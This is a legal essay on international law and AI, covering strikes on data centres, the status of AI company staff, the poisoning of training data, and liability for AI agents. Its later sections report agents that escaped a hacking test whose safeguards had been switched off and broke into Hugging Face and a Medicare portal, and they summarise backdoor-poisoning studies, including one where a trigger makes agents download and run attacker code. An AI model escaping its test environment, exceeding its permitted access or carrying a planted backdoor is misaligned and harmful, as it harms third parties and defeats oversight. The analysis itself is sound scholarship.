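Additional Protocol I binds both Russia and Ukraine as a treaty. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines their justifications for striking data centres, which differ in form. Russia names particular buildings and says Ukraine's armed forces use them. If that is true, the first condition is probably met. But Russia has offered little public evidence, and Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, denies that the country's data centres are military targets. He also says they carry alerts about incoming missiles. If so, Russian commanders should expect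 a successful strike to cause deaths elsewhere by delaying those alerts.

Commentators in Russian state media have given broader reasons for the strikes. In Sputnik's *Russia’s Methodical Data Center Strikes Wiping Out Ukraine’s Dual-Use Digital Infrastructure* (2026), the analyst Alexei Leonkov claims that the centres carried command and intelligence data, but also welcomes how much it would cost Ukraine to replace them. A retired colonel, Rustem Klupov, told the agency that the strikes would affect Ukraine's approach to negotiations. Neither expense nor political pressure counts as a military advantage. These commentators don't speak for the government, and a strike on a military objective doesn't become unlawful just because the attacker also hopes for other benefits. But if Russia can't show that the centres had a military use, those benefits don't make them lawful targets.

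Ukraine has talked more openly about retaliation. A senior official told Politico that Ukraine "wanted to show the Russians that both sides can play in this game", according to *Data Center Strikes*, Fakti.bg's translation of the report. Article 52(1) of the Protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so Russia's attacks on Ukrainian civilian data centres wouldn't entitle Ukraine to attack Russian ones. But a retaliatory motive doesn't weaken Ukraine's legal case if the Yandex sites were military objectives. Politico also reported that the strikes aimed to disrupt military planning and communications, which is a legally acceptable kind of reason.

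The evidence for Ukraine's military reason is mostly indirect. Samuel Bendett, an American expert on Russian military technology, told the Kyiv Independent that Russia's military AI programmes depend on some of the same chips, computing resources and specialists as its commercial developers. Russia has also announced plans to give developers data from drone attacks to train their models on. If a Yandex centre was doing that training, Ukraine would have a strong case, but a general dependence on civilian computing doesn't show what was happening in the building in Vladimir. A fellow at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Politico that the strikes probably violated the law of armed conflict.

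Zelensky also said that the strikes had made it "easier to breathe" on social media because there were fewer Russian bots. Researchers found no evidence that the strikes had directly disrupted Russian disinformation. Even if they had, hosting bots or propaganda accounts doesn't by itself make a data centre a military objective, according to Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of armed conflict (summarised in UA.News, *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers disrupt services in Russia*).

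One precedent is NATO's bombing of the headquarters of Serbian state television in Belgrade in April 1999, which killed 16 people. NATO complained about the station's propaganda but also said the station's equipment was part of the army's communications network. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia thought propaganda alone would have been a doubtful justification. It recommended against investigating the bombing, largely because it accepted that the communications network was NATO's main target.

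The two countries also differ in how much an attacker gains from each strike. A former head of Yandex in Ukraine estimates that about 80% of Russia's data centres are in or near Moscow, and sanctions make their equipment hard to replace. Ukraine's network is more dispersed, and Bendett thinks Russia would have to hit a hundred sites continuously to knock the country offline. If backups can remove a definite military advantage, Russia would find it harder than Ukraine to justify destroying a single data centre. But scarcity doesn't make a data centre a military target, so it wouldn't help Ukraine justify striking one that did no military work.

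### Separating military from civilian computing

The defending state must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks. At its simplest, this means keeping military installations away from civilians, as *Taking Care Against the Computer* (McKenzie and Massingham, 2021) explains. For data centres, Just Security distinguishes three ways to do this. An army can build its own centre, as South Korea has done. It can rent commercial equipment but keep it in separate buildings, or in self-contained units like those Amazon makes for the Pentagon. If it has to share a building, it can at least choose one that holds no hospital or banking data.

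An army has to separate its computing from civilian computing only as far as is practicable in military terms, and separation has drawbacks. Israel has argued that commercial clouds give it computing power that government centres can't match. A separate centre is also easier for the enemy to identify and to attack lawfully. An army might therefore feel safer among civilian customers, although the law forbids using civilians to shield military objectives. If the defending army breaks these rules, the attacker must still respect proportionality and take its own precautions. For example, an Iranian commander would have to consider harm to an Emirati bank's customers even if the US military had rented servers beside the bank's.

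Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) point out in *Data Centers at War* that where states build data centres in peacetime, and how they protect them, may determine how much danger civilians face if war comes. The Ukrainian hosting company MiroHost lost its Kyiv centre on 23 September, but only about one customer in 20 had problems because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia (Stokel-Walker, *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів*). Russian law has required companies to keep certain data inside the country since 2015, which makes such foreign backups harder to arrange.

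Moving military work abroad can also protect it. Israel's intelligence Unit 8200 reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft data centres in the Netherlands until Microsoft ended the unit's access in 2025. Such a centre could contribute as much to Israel's operations as one in Tel Aviv. But an enemy that bombed it would be using force in a NATO member state, which would raise the separate question of whether it had any right to do so.

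### When AI company staff lose their protection

An AI company's employees are civilians unless they belong to the armed forces. An enemy may not target them, even if they work in a building that is a lawful target. It must also count their expected deaths when deciding whether to attack that building. Under Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I, civilians lose their protection from attack "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

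The ICRC's 2009 guidance sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. The harm must follow directly from the act, or from a coordinated military operation of which the act is an integral part. The person must act in support of one side and against the other. Not all states have adopted this guidance, and the American approach is somewhat broader.

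A technician who repairs the cooling in a data centre doesn't meet the second condition, even if the army's targeting model runs there. Neither does a researcher who trains a general-purpose model, because someone else must still adapt it, deploy it and use it to choose a target. The ICRC treats workers in arms factories the same way. By contrast, an engineer who sits with a military unit and adjusts a model to find a particular convoy for an imminent strike would be taking a direct part in hostilities, as would an employee who directs an AI agent to disable the enemy's air defences during a raid.

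Routine maintenance of targeting software is harder to classify. An engineer who fixes a fault during a quiet month is improving the army's general capacity, much like a mechanic servicing aircraft at a factory. If the same engineer restores the software during a battle so that waiting crews can fire, the repair looks like part of the operation. The engineer might do both jobs from the same desk in California, and the enemy would have little way to tell them apart. In case of doubt, the enemy must presume that the engineer has civilian status, as it must with buildings.

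The ICRC thinks the engineer regains protection once the direct participation ends. The United States and some other states think that a person who participates repeatedly may remain a target between operations. They argue that otherwise someone could help direct strikes every day and be immune from attack between strikes.

Some experts consulted by the ICRC doubted whether civilian scientists should keep their protection if their knowledge might decide a war, as with the nuclear weapons experts of the Second World War. A government that believed a few AI researchers were equally important might make the same argument. The general view is still that scientists and weapons experts are protected, and a rule that removed protection because of talent would be hard to limit. The enemy would have to guess who was indispensable, and might kill people whose work never reached a battlefield.

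Unlike civilian employees, those who join the armed forces are lawful targets whatever they are doing. In June 2025, the US Army commissioned four technology executives as officers in its Reserve, including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer. While on active duty they would be lawful targets in a war, even if they only gave advice. Under the ICRC's guidance, a reservist who has returned to civilian life is a civilian again.

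## How is the poisoning of training data classified?

Most of the legal tests depend on an act's effects. Lawyers can date a missile strike and list what it destroyed, but poisoned training data may harm nobody for years, and the eventual victims may be people the poisoner never thought about. The same poisoning can therefore look trivial or very grave depending on when a government or court examines it.

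### How planted data changes a model

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large amount of text. Training makes it better at predicting that text, whether or not the text is true. If a certain kind of answer repeatedly follows a certain phrase, the model learns that pattern much as it learns grammar.

Some poisoning makes a model worse or slants its answers. Other poisoning plants a backdoor, which is harder to find because it is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a phrase or a mark in a picture. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, compares a backdoored model to soldiers whose training an enemy has secretly altered so that they rush into the middle of any room with a red carpet. Their commander wouldn't notice until a mission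 took them into such a room. Likewise, a developer's tests won't reveal a backdoor unless someone happens to guess the trigger and include it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tested. Researchers had previously assumed that a poisoner had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would be impractical for large models. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked even for the largest models,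 which were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For those models, the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training data.

The backdoor in the study made models produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour to teach. The study didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, and further training on clean data gradually weakened a similar backdoor. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on both its size and how far its training has progressed.

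A backdoor planted in pretraining can survive later training, at least in small models. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in models of up to 4 billion weights, then used clean data to train them as agents that type commands into a computer. The trigger made an agent issue a command to download and run a program of the poisoner's choice. When the trigger was ordinary text that could turn up in a user's own files, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for about 93% of the test requests, compared with 13% for the smallest. Without the trigger, the largest model almost never did so, and it scored about as well as a clean model on tests of ability. The poison contained about 240 times as much text as the 250 documents, but the largest model still sometimes issued the command when the researchers used a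 two-hundredth of that amount.

Larger models aren't always more vulnerable. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over its competitor. After later training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million weights kept less than 15%. This may differ from the result for backdoors because a preference shows up in ordinary answers, where later training can correct it, while a backdoor stays hidden.

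Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* uses the 2025 finding to conclude that contaminating a rival's training data is a cheap form of sabotage. The documents cost little to produce, but the poisoner still has to get them into the right dataset and past the developer's filters. Anthropic thinks this step was always the poisoner's main difficulty, rather than the number of documents needed. It also thinks poisoning is somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the poisoner must act first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model.

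### Is poisoning a rival's data force or intervention?

Corn and Jensen, law professors who discuss sabotaging China's AI research, think data poisoning is unlikely to be a use of force. That fits the scale-and-effects test at the time of the act, when the machines still run and nobody has been hurt. They also think it would not necessarily be prohibited intervention. Corrupting data could be coercive if the United States meant to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative, but an operation that only slowed some research might do neither.

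Corn and Jensen qualify their conclusion by saying that the answer varies with the source of the data and with how valuable the data is at that stage of AI development. Poisoning the data for an experiment that engineers will soon discard is therefore a much easier case than poisoning the final training data for a national health service's model. Corn and Jensen also concede that there is little state practice, if any, to go on.

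A victim state could also claim a breach of its sovereignty, but that claim may be weak. According to an article in Lawfare, states most need protection against other states' unauthorised access to their AI training infrastructure, and legal tests based on harmful effects or coercion don't provide it. Even a rule against such access wouldn't cover poisoned text that a developer collects from the open web.

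### A poisoned model in a hospital

Suppose State A corrupts the medical records that a company in State B uses to train a model that recommends drug doses. State A chooses a rare combination of illnesses as the trigger. The model passes its tests, and hospitals start using it. Eighteen months after the poisoning, it recommends overdoses for patients with that combination, and 12 of them die.

A missile that killed 12 patients would be a use of force on any view and probably an armed attack. Foreseeable consequences count, and anyone who corrupts dosing records can foresee wrong doses. State A would therefore have a weak argument that its act was remote from the deaths because the company chose the data, the hospitals bought the model, and doctors followed its advice.

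State A would have a better defence if it had poisoned general web text to make chatbots less reliable, and the company had later adapted one of those chatbots for hospitals without State A's knowledge. The same deaths would then have been foreseeable only in the vague sense that people use chatbots for many purposes. Whether an aircraft crash is foreseeable also depends on what was poisoned. Poisoning the engine data used to train a model that tells mechanics when to replace a part makes a crash foreseeable, even though a mechanic might catch the mistake. A crash is probably not foreseeable if the poisoned model is a general-purpose one that a mechanic happens to consult.

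Corn and Jensen's argument therefore works best for poisoning that ruins a model before anyone relies on it. They accept that cyber sabotage can sometimes amount to force, but they don't seem to give enough weight to concealment. If the poisoning is crude, the model fails its tests and the developer loses time and money, but if it is carefully hidden, the model can pass and be used in a hospital. The more skilfully State A hides the poisoning, the harder it is for State A to claim that it was only slowing down research.

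State B might also find the backdoor before anyone dies, when State A would appear only to have altered data. State B would then have little basis for using force in self-defence, however dangerous the model was, because it could prevent the harm by switching the model off.

If State B is at war, it may not know which body of law to apply. In the hospital scenario in CCDCOE's online handbook, investigators know that a state was responsible but not yet whether it was a political rival or a country at war with the victim. They have to analyse the incident under both peacetime law and the law of armed conflict.

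### Who is the attacker when a deceived weapon fires?

If a poisoned model controls a weapon in wartime and the weapon fires on civilians, the attacker could be either the army that owns the weapon or the enemy that poisoned the model. Kwik worries that each side will say the other was the attacker, so that neither fulfils an attacker's duties towards civilians.

Older cases are easier to classify than data poisoning. An army that drops a guided bomb is still the attacker if a smokescreen sends the bomb off course, while a hacker who takes over a drone and fires its missiles becomes the attacker. A poisoner has less control than the hacker but may have much more influence than the soldier who lays smoke.

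Kwik's solution is to ask what harm the poisoner intended or could reasonably foresee. He applies this test to five aims an army might have when it deceives an enemy's AI system.

| What the poisoner wants the weapon to do | Is the poisoner the attacker? |
|---|---|
| Fire on its owner's forces | Yes |
| Fire on civilians | Yes |
| Waste its fire on anything except the poisoner's forces | Yes, if harm to people or property is reasonably foreseeable |
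| Ignore the poisoner's soldiers | Usually not, because the weapon becomes less violent |
| Make more mistakes of any kind | Yes, if harm to people or property is reasonably foreseeable |

This goes further than the 2020 Oslo Manual, written by an international group of experts. According to Kwik, the manual makes the interfering party responsible if it chooses the targets or intends indiscriminate fire. If that party only foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate, the manual leaves the attacker's duties with the owner. Kwik would transfer those duties to the poisoner in that case too, because even a careful owner may be unable to detect the manipulation before the weapon fires. This seems better for civilians, since it gives the duties to the side that knows about the manipulation.

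Articles of War's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), a blog post by Kwik, describes a fictional occupying army that guards a town with AI sentry guns. The guns shoot dozens of civilians coming home from the market, all carrying toy turtles that a vendor had handed out. The occupier's enemy had made the turtles with a shell pattern that the guns mistook for a rifle. (Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a real turtle in 2017 that Google's image classifier took for a rifle from almost every angle.) The enemy wanted civilians to die, so Kwik regards handing out the turtles as an attack on civilians, carried out through the occupier's own guns.

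The turtles deceived a model that had already been trained. Suppose instead that the enemy had planted pictures in the training data to make the guns mistake umbrellas for rifles and waste ammunition. If the enemy knew that the guns were about to be installed beside the market in the rainy season, it could foresee the deaths. It would be the attacker whether or not it wanted anyone to die, and it should have called the operation off, because making the guns waste some ammunition couldn't justify dozens of deaths.

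The answer changes if the enemy planted the pictures a year earlier, when the guns were a prototype that might have ended up on a ship. Kwik discusses a similar case, in which poisoning makes a weapon more aggressive, but its owner will choose where to use it and won't do so until the following month. He thinks the harm is then too abstract to be foreseeable. The poisoner still owes civilians constant care, but doesn't have to weigh hypothetical deaths. In general, he expects poisoning to count as an attack less often than other ways of deceiving AI, with backdoors the kind of poisoning most likely to count because the poisoner can often choose when to trigger them.

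The occupier has some responsibility in every version. It must monitor its guns and stop them when they start shooting shoppers, but it is responsible only for manipulation that it could have foreseen and identified. Kwik leaves open what happens when a poisoned model only gives advice and an officer then orders the strike. The answer may depend on whether it was reasonable for the officer to trust the advice, and whether the poisoner could foresee that trust.

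### Ruse or perfidy?

Armies may lawfully deceive each other with ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false radio messages. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 15*, a state at war builds fake networks on which enemy hackers waste their time. Much poisoning of military models would also be a ruse. If State A poisons the training data for State B's drones so that they overlook soldiers who wear a certain patch, the patch works like camouflage.

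Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids an army to kill, injure or capture an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting him to trust in the protection of the law of armed conflict and then betraying that trust. A soldier who pretends to surrender and then opens fire commits perfidy.

Suppose the poisoned data makes State B's drones classify anyone with the patch as Red Cross staff. The drones do not fire, and State A's soldiers walk to State B's position and kill the troops there. State A has exploited State B's respect for the law, though it may have deceived only a machine.

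The Tallinn experts disagreed about a similar example, in which malware is made to look as if it comes from a legitimate medical source and stops an enemy commander's pacemaker. Most of them considered this perfidy. The others replied that "confidence presupposes human involvement", and Price (2020) argues that they were right, because the rule concerns human trust. Kwik also prefers this reading, since a machine only executes its program, but he thinks the case for perfidy is stronger if the poisoned model's output convinces a human operator to call off a strike. State A can see that the drones spare its soldiers, but it may not know whether the software labels them "Red Cross" or "tree".

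Reading "confidence" as human trust follows the word's ordinary meaning but fits the rule's purpose less well. White, Kwik and Velenczei (2026) explain in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* that the ban preserves fighters' confidence in signals of protection, and that each element of perfidy becomes unsettled when machines deal with machines. If State B's drones kept sparing false Red Cross workers who then killed its troops, its engineers would presumably make the drones less likely to spare anyone identified as a Red Cross worker. Real Red Cross workers would then be in the same danger as if State A had fooled a person.

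Another trick Kwik discusses is making the enemy's model falsely detect dozens of civilians around an arms depot, so that the enemy cancels a strike as disproportionate. This resembles using human shields, but his first instinct is that it doesn't count as such because no real civilian is in danger. He accepts that others could reasonably disagree.

### Poisoned in peace, harmful in war

An army that wants to corrupt its enemy's targeting model will usually have to act before the war, while the developer is still collecting data. Conti, writing in Articles of War, recommends that the United States carry out covert operations of this kind. White's essay *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (2026) argues that the real gap in the law is in this period before the war. Once a war has begun, poisoning that can reasonably be expected to kill people may be an attack like any other. But the law of armed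 conflict applies because a conflict exists, and neither preparing for a war nor causing harm in it makes that law apply to an act committed beforehand.

Poisoned training data may do no harm for years. In a hypothetical case, State A plants corrupted pictures in a dataset in 2027, and a company in State B uses the dataset to train a targeting model in 2028. War breaks out in 2029, and in 2030 the poisoned model directs State B's artillery at a school.

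State A's act could be dated to 2027, when it poisoned the data, or to 2030, when children died. State A did nothing in 2030, but in 2027 there was no war, nobody was hurt, and it could foresee little about where the model would operate. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility favour 2027, because a state commits a breach by a completed act when it performs the act, even if the effects continue. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that planting malware that activates after a delay is already an attack if the intended harm is serious enough, while some thought that no attack occurs until it activates. On the majority's approach, State A's act would belong to 2027, when the rules on attacks didn't yet apply.

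A backdoor can remove this difficulty if State A has to supply the trigger. Showing the model the trigger in 2030 would be a new act, carried out in wartime by people who could see what they were attacking. But if the trigger is ordinary text or scenery, State B's own surroundings can set it off. State A then does nothing more after 2027, as with poisoning that makes the model worse at everything.

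The gap is somewhat narrower than White suggests, because the ban on the use of force also applies in peacetime. If State A could foresee in 2027 that the poisoning would kill people in peacetime, State B could call it a use of force. This argument is stronger for a hospital's model than for a targeting model, which might not be used until a war that may never come. White also mentions human rights law, but points out that it does little to regulate what states do outside their own territory.

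White suggests looking again at the Martens Clause, a provision dating from 1899 under which principles of humanity and the public conscience still protect people in cases the treaties don't cover. He would ask whether the poisoner could foresee harm, whether the system was essential to civilians, and whether anyone could reverse the damage. He admits that lawyers traditionally confine the clause to armed conflict and that it doesn't provide precise rules.

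Older case law gives him more support than he claims. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice described elementary considerations of humanity as "even more exacting in peace than in war", and held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about mines in its waters. In *Nicaragua*, it faulted the United States for laying mines near Nicaraguan ports without warning shipping. Like a minefield, a poisoned dataset stays dangerous after the people who created it have left, and anyone may run into it. The comparison fails when it comes to warnings, because a minefield can still keep enemy ships away after one, while a warning about a poisoned dataset would let State B delete the pictures and train again. State A would therefore never give one voluntarily.

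### When the poison reaches other models

A saboteur who breaks into one company's private files can limit the damage to that company's models, but many developers train on the same public data. Graf and colleagues note that Common Crawl, a collection of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents in one large training dataset and all of those in two others. They estimate that comments planted on web pages could end up in about 0.13% of the documents in such a collection. Poisoned data that State A planted on the web to harm one laboratory in State B could therefore reach laboratories in a dozen countries, including State A itself.

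During an armed conflict, this could make the operation unlawful even if the intended target was military. Additional Protocol I forbids attacks whose effects the attacker can't limit as the law requires. State A could defend a backdoor with a very narrow trigger, such as the markings on State B's tanks, by arguing that civilian models would carry the backdoor but never act on it. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, poisoned models produced the harmful command in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger. But if the trigger was an ordinary phrase, or if the poison made models less accurate, State A couldn't list the affected models or estimate the harm to their users.

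In peacetime, every country where the poison caused enough damage could have its own claim against State A, whatever State A intended. Poisoning public data would also be very hard to justify as a countermeasure, because it would affect countries that had done nothing wrong, and State A couldn't recall copies of the data or remove what their models had already learned.

Artists use a technically similar method when they alter images of their own work with tools such as Nightshade, so that models trained on the images without permission learn the wrong associations. But these artists are private individuals protecting their own property, not states.

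The wide use of public data also makes the culprit harder to identify. Investigators who found a backdoor in State B's hospital model would first have to find the documents that caused it among billions of others. They would then have to show who wrote those documents, and that the author meant to target State B rather than another developer that used the same data. State A's lawyers could point out that its own companies' models had the same backdoor.

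## Who answers when an AI agent breaks in without orders?

In the examples so far, State A always meant to do something to State B, even if only to spy. In 2026, two intrusions came to light that AI agents had carried out while OpenAI was testing its models. No government had ordered them and, as far as anyone has shown, no person had intended them.

### Hugging Face and Medicare

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its most capable models could hack. It intended the test to stay inside a closed system, so it had switched off some of the safeguards that normally stop the models from hacking. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the test answers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's own reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets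 that seem related to the test.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents involved were its own. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites Reuters' sources, who said that OpenAI didn't notice the intrusion until after the FBI had heard about it.

The other intrusion happened earlier but became known later. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the chronology from documents the government released in November. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it notified Services Australia, which runs Medicare, through an email address for public tip-offs.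 Staff found the message the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident eight days after that. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or deleted anything, though the agent had created a small test file on the server.

On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare intrusion without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and the company has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed similar events.

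Governments have treated these incidents as matters of security and regulation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said he was deeply disappointed at how long OpenAI took to tell his government, which has set up a task force. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence agency, published security advice about the Hugging Face intrusion, more than seven weeks before it learned that an agent from the same company, OpenAI, had already been inside a Medicare server. No government appears to have claimed publicly that either intrusion broke international law.

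Such a claim would have been weak even if American intelligence officers had done the same things on purpose. Neither intrusion comes close to a use of force. Hugging Face is also an American company, and the ban on force governs relations between states. The agents passed through other parties' machines on the way, so another country might have a complaint if any of those machines were on its territory. Opening the Medicare files would have been espionage, which the prevailing view permits in peacetime if the method is lawful. Australia could still argue that the entry itself violated its sovereignty, especially as the server did government work. The African Union's position would support that argument because it sets no minimum level of harm. A test that requires significant harm would not support it, since an official briefing to the Australian minister called the incident "low impact".

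### Was either intrusion an act of the United States?

A private company's acts do not normally count as its government's. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility contain several exceptions, and lawyers would try to apply four of them to an AI developer.

Article 4 covers a state's organs, such as its army, police and ministries, and OpenAI isn't one. In its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, the International Court of Justice accepted that a group can count as an organ if it depends completely on the state, but a company with private investors and millions of paying customers is far from completely dependent. It also wouldn't matter if some of the company's staff were army reservists, because Article 4 covers officials only when they act in their official capacity.

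Article 5 covers private bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The Commission's example is a security firm whose guards run a prison. A company that tests its own product is doing ordinary business, probably even if a statute requires the test, because obeying a safety regulation isn't exercising the regulator's powers. Article 5 could apply if a government delegated its official evaluation of dangerous models to a private laboratory and the agents escaped from there.

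Under Article 8, a state is responsible for the conduct of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The Court set a high threshold in *Nicaragua*. It did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' abuses of civilians because the United States, though it had helped the contras, did not have effective control of the operations during which the abuses took place. A developer's contracts with the Pentagon are therefore not enough to make the United States responsible for the developer's conduct. Nobody has suggested that the American government told OpenAI to enter either system.

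Article 8 becomes harder to apply if a government commissions the test. Suppose State A's intelligence service pays a company to test how well its agents can hack inside a closed network, and the agents escape and break into a ministry in State B. The Commission's commentary says that a state that gives lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally assume the risk that they will carry out those instructions unlawfully, so State A would probably escape responsibility unless it had effective control of the test. If State A's own officers had run the test, it could not defend itself by arguing that the agents had gone beyond the test, because Article 7 makes a state answer for its organs even when they exceed their authority. The rules therefore give governments a reason to leave their most dangerous tests to contractors.

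Article 11 covers private conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. In November 1979, Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The Court held that the seizure was not originally Iran's act, but that the continuing occupation became one after Ayatollah Khomeini approved it and the authorities decided to keep the hostages. Approval alone is not adoption, so an American official who praised the agents' skill would not have made the Medicare intrusion an American act. If an American agency had taken over the access and kept copying files, the United States would have been responsible for that copying.

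On the public facts, none of these articles applies. Australia therefore can't take countermeasures against the United States for the intrusion itself, but it can still regulate OpenAI, stop buying its products or take other steps that need no legal justification.

### What did the home state have to prevent?

A state that isn't responsible for an intrusion may still be responsible for letting it happen. It would be breaching a duty that lawyers call due diligence and trace to *Corfu Channel*. In that case, the International Court of Justice held that Albania must have known about the mines in its waters and should have warned ships, although it never found that Albania had laid them.

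*Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies the duty to computer networks. A state must take feasible measures against an operation from its territory if it knows or should know about it and the operation has serious adverse consequences for another state. Most of the manual's experts rejected any general duty to take precautions before a threat appears. Finland and the Netherlands say the narrower duty binds them, while the United States and Britain say that state practice does not yet support it. Australia has said only that a state aware of a wrongful operation from its territory "should" take reasonable steps to end it.

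The Medicare case would fail under the Tallinn version because the consequences were not serious and there is no public evidence that the US government knew anything before Australia did. The intrusion seems to have ended within about an hour, and even OpenAI may not have known about it for almost two months.

A broader duty would apply earlier. According to an article in Just Security, states must arguably exercise care when they allow anyone to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. On this view, the duty covers malfunctions as well as misuse, and protects foreign companies and individuals as well as foreign states. To comply, a government might have to make developers isolate their tests, monitor them and report any escape. How much it must do would depend on what it can foresee, so the Hugging Face intrusion matters for later cases. Since July 2026 the United States has known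 that agents can escape from a leading developer's test, a risk it could still have called theoretical in June.

The best precedent for the broader duty involves a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. Although the company didn't intend the harm, an arbitral tribunal ordered Canada to pay, and in 1941 declared that no state may permit the use of its territory in a way that causes serious damage by fumes in another. But Canada had agreed by treaty to the arbitration and accepted liability for the damage, and the tribunal required serious harm and clear and convincing evidence. An agent that shut down a foreign hospital might do comparable harm, but one that only read some unpublished statistics would not.

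States could settle who is liable by treaty, as they did for spacecraft. Under a 1972 convention, the state that launches a space object pays for any damage the object does on the ground, even if no one was at fault or a private company owns it. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million Canadian dollars. No such treaty covers AI agents. One would achieve little unless the United States and China agreed to it, and they would expect to pay the most under it.

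### Can anyone prosecute the company?

Schneier asks why the American authorities aren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compares the case with the Morris worm of 1988, which was also an experiment that got out of hand. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and spread much faster than he expected. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the unauthorised access, even if he had not intended the damage. The comparison fails on intent, since OpenAI says it did not intend its agents to enter anyone else's computers.

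Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a prosecution would succeed. He told AFP that the company would have to be at least reckless, meaning that it was substantially certain the crime would occur and went ahead anyway (eNCA, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*). Other critics think the focus on what the agents did lets the company off too easily. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, notes that people decided to switch off the safeguards (NPR, *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*). The intrusion did begin with human choices, but switching off safeguards inside a system the company believed was closed is better evidence of carelessness than of intent to break into Hugging Face.

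British law has the same difficulty. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies only if a person intends to obtain access and knows that it is unauthorised. The law firm HSF Kramer thinks section 3, on impairing computers, would probably not help either, although it extends to "causing an act to be done", which could describe setting an agent to work. Section 3 covers recklessness only about the harm that a knowingly unauthorised act may do. A developer that had no idea its agent would enter another company's computers has not knowingly done anything unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) calls this a potential gap and asks whether it should be an offence to release such a system negligently or recklessly.

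In October the Australian government was still considering whether the Medicare intrusion broke Australian law. Australia's Criminal Code also requires intention and knowledge for the basic offence of unauthorised access, but it has an unusual rule that lets a court find a company's intention in a "corporate culture" that encouraged or tolerated the offence. Prosecutors would first have to show that an employee, officer or agent of the company had committed the act, and "agent" here almost certainly means a person or firm acting for the company, not software.

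Civil claims are easier because they don't require a criminal state of mind. A court could ask whether OpenAI took reasonable care in designing and monitoring the test. It could also hold the company strictly liable, as some lawyers would like. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face in the course of their work, the company might be liable regardless of what its managers knew. No court has decided whether an employer's liability extends to an AI agent. Calo expects later defendants to have more trouble than OpenAI because they can't claim that such an event was unforeseeable. Hugging Face has said it won't sue for now.

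Regulators can avoid the question of intention by requiring companies to report incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. Australia is considering a similar rule, which OpenAI and Anthropic say they would welcome.

Domestic criminal law can apply to OpenAI, but it usually requires an intention that OpenAI did not have. The law of state responsibility does not generally require intention, but it applies to a government only if that government was involved in the intrusion, as it would be if it deployed the agent itself.

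### When a state's own agent goes beyond its task

Suppose State A's intelligence service sends an AI agent to copy a model's weights from a laboratory in State B. The agent shuts down the building's cooling system, and the resulting fire kills two technicians. The service is an organ of State A, so the decision to deploy the agent is State A's act. The remaining question is whether State A used force, given that it only meant to spy.

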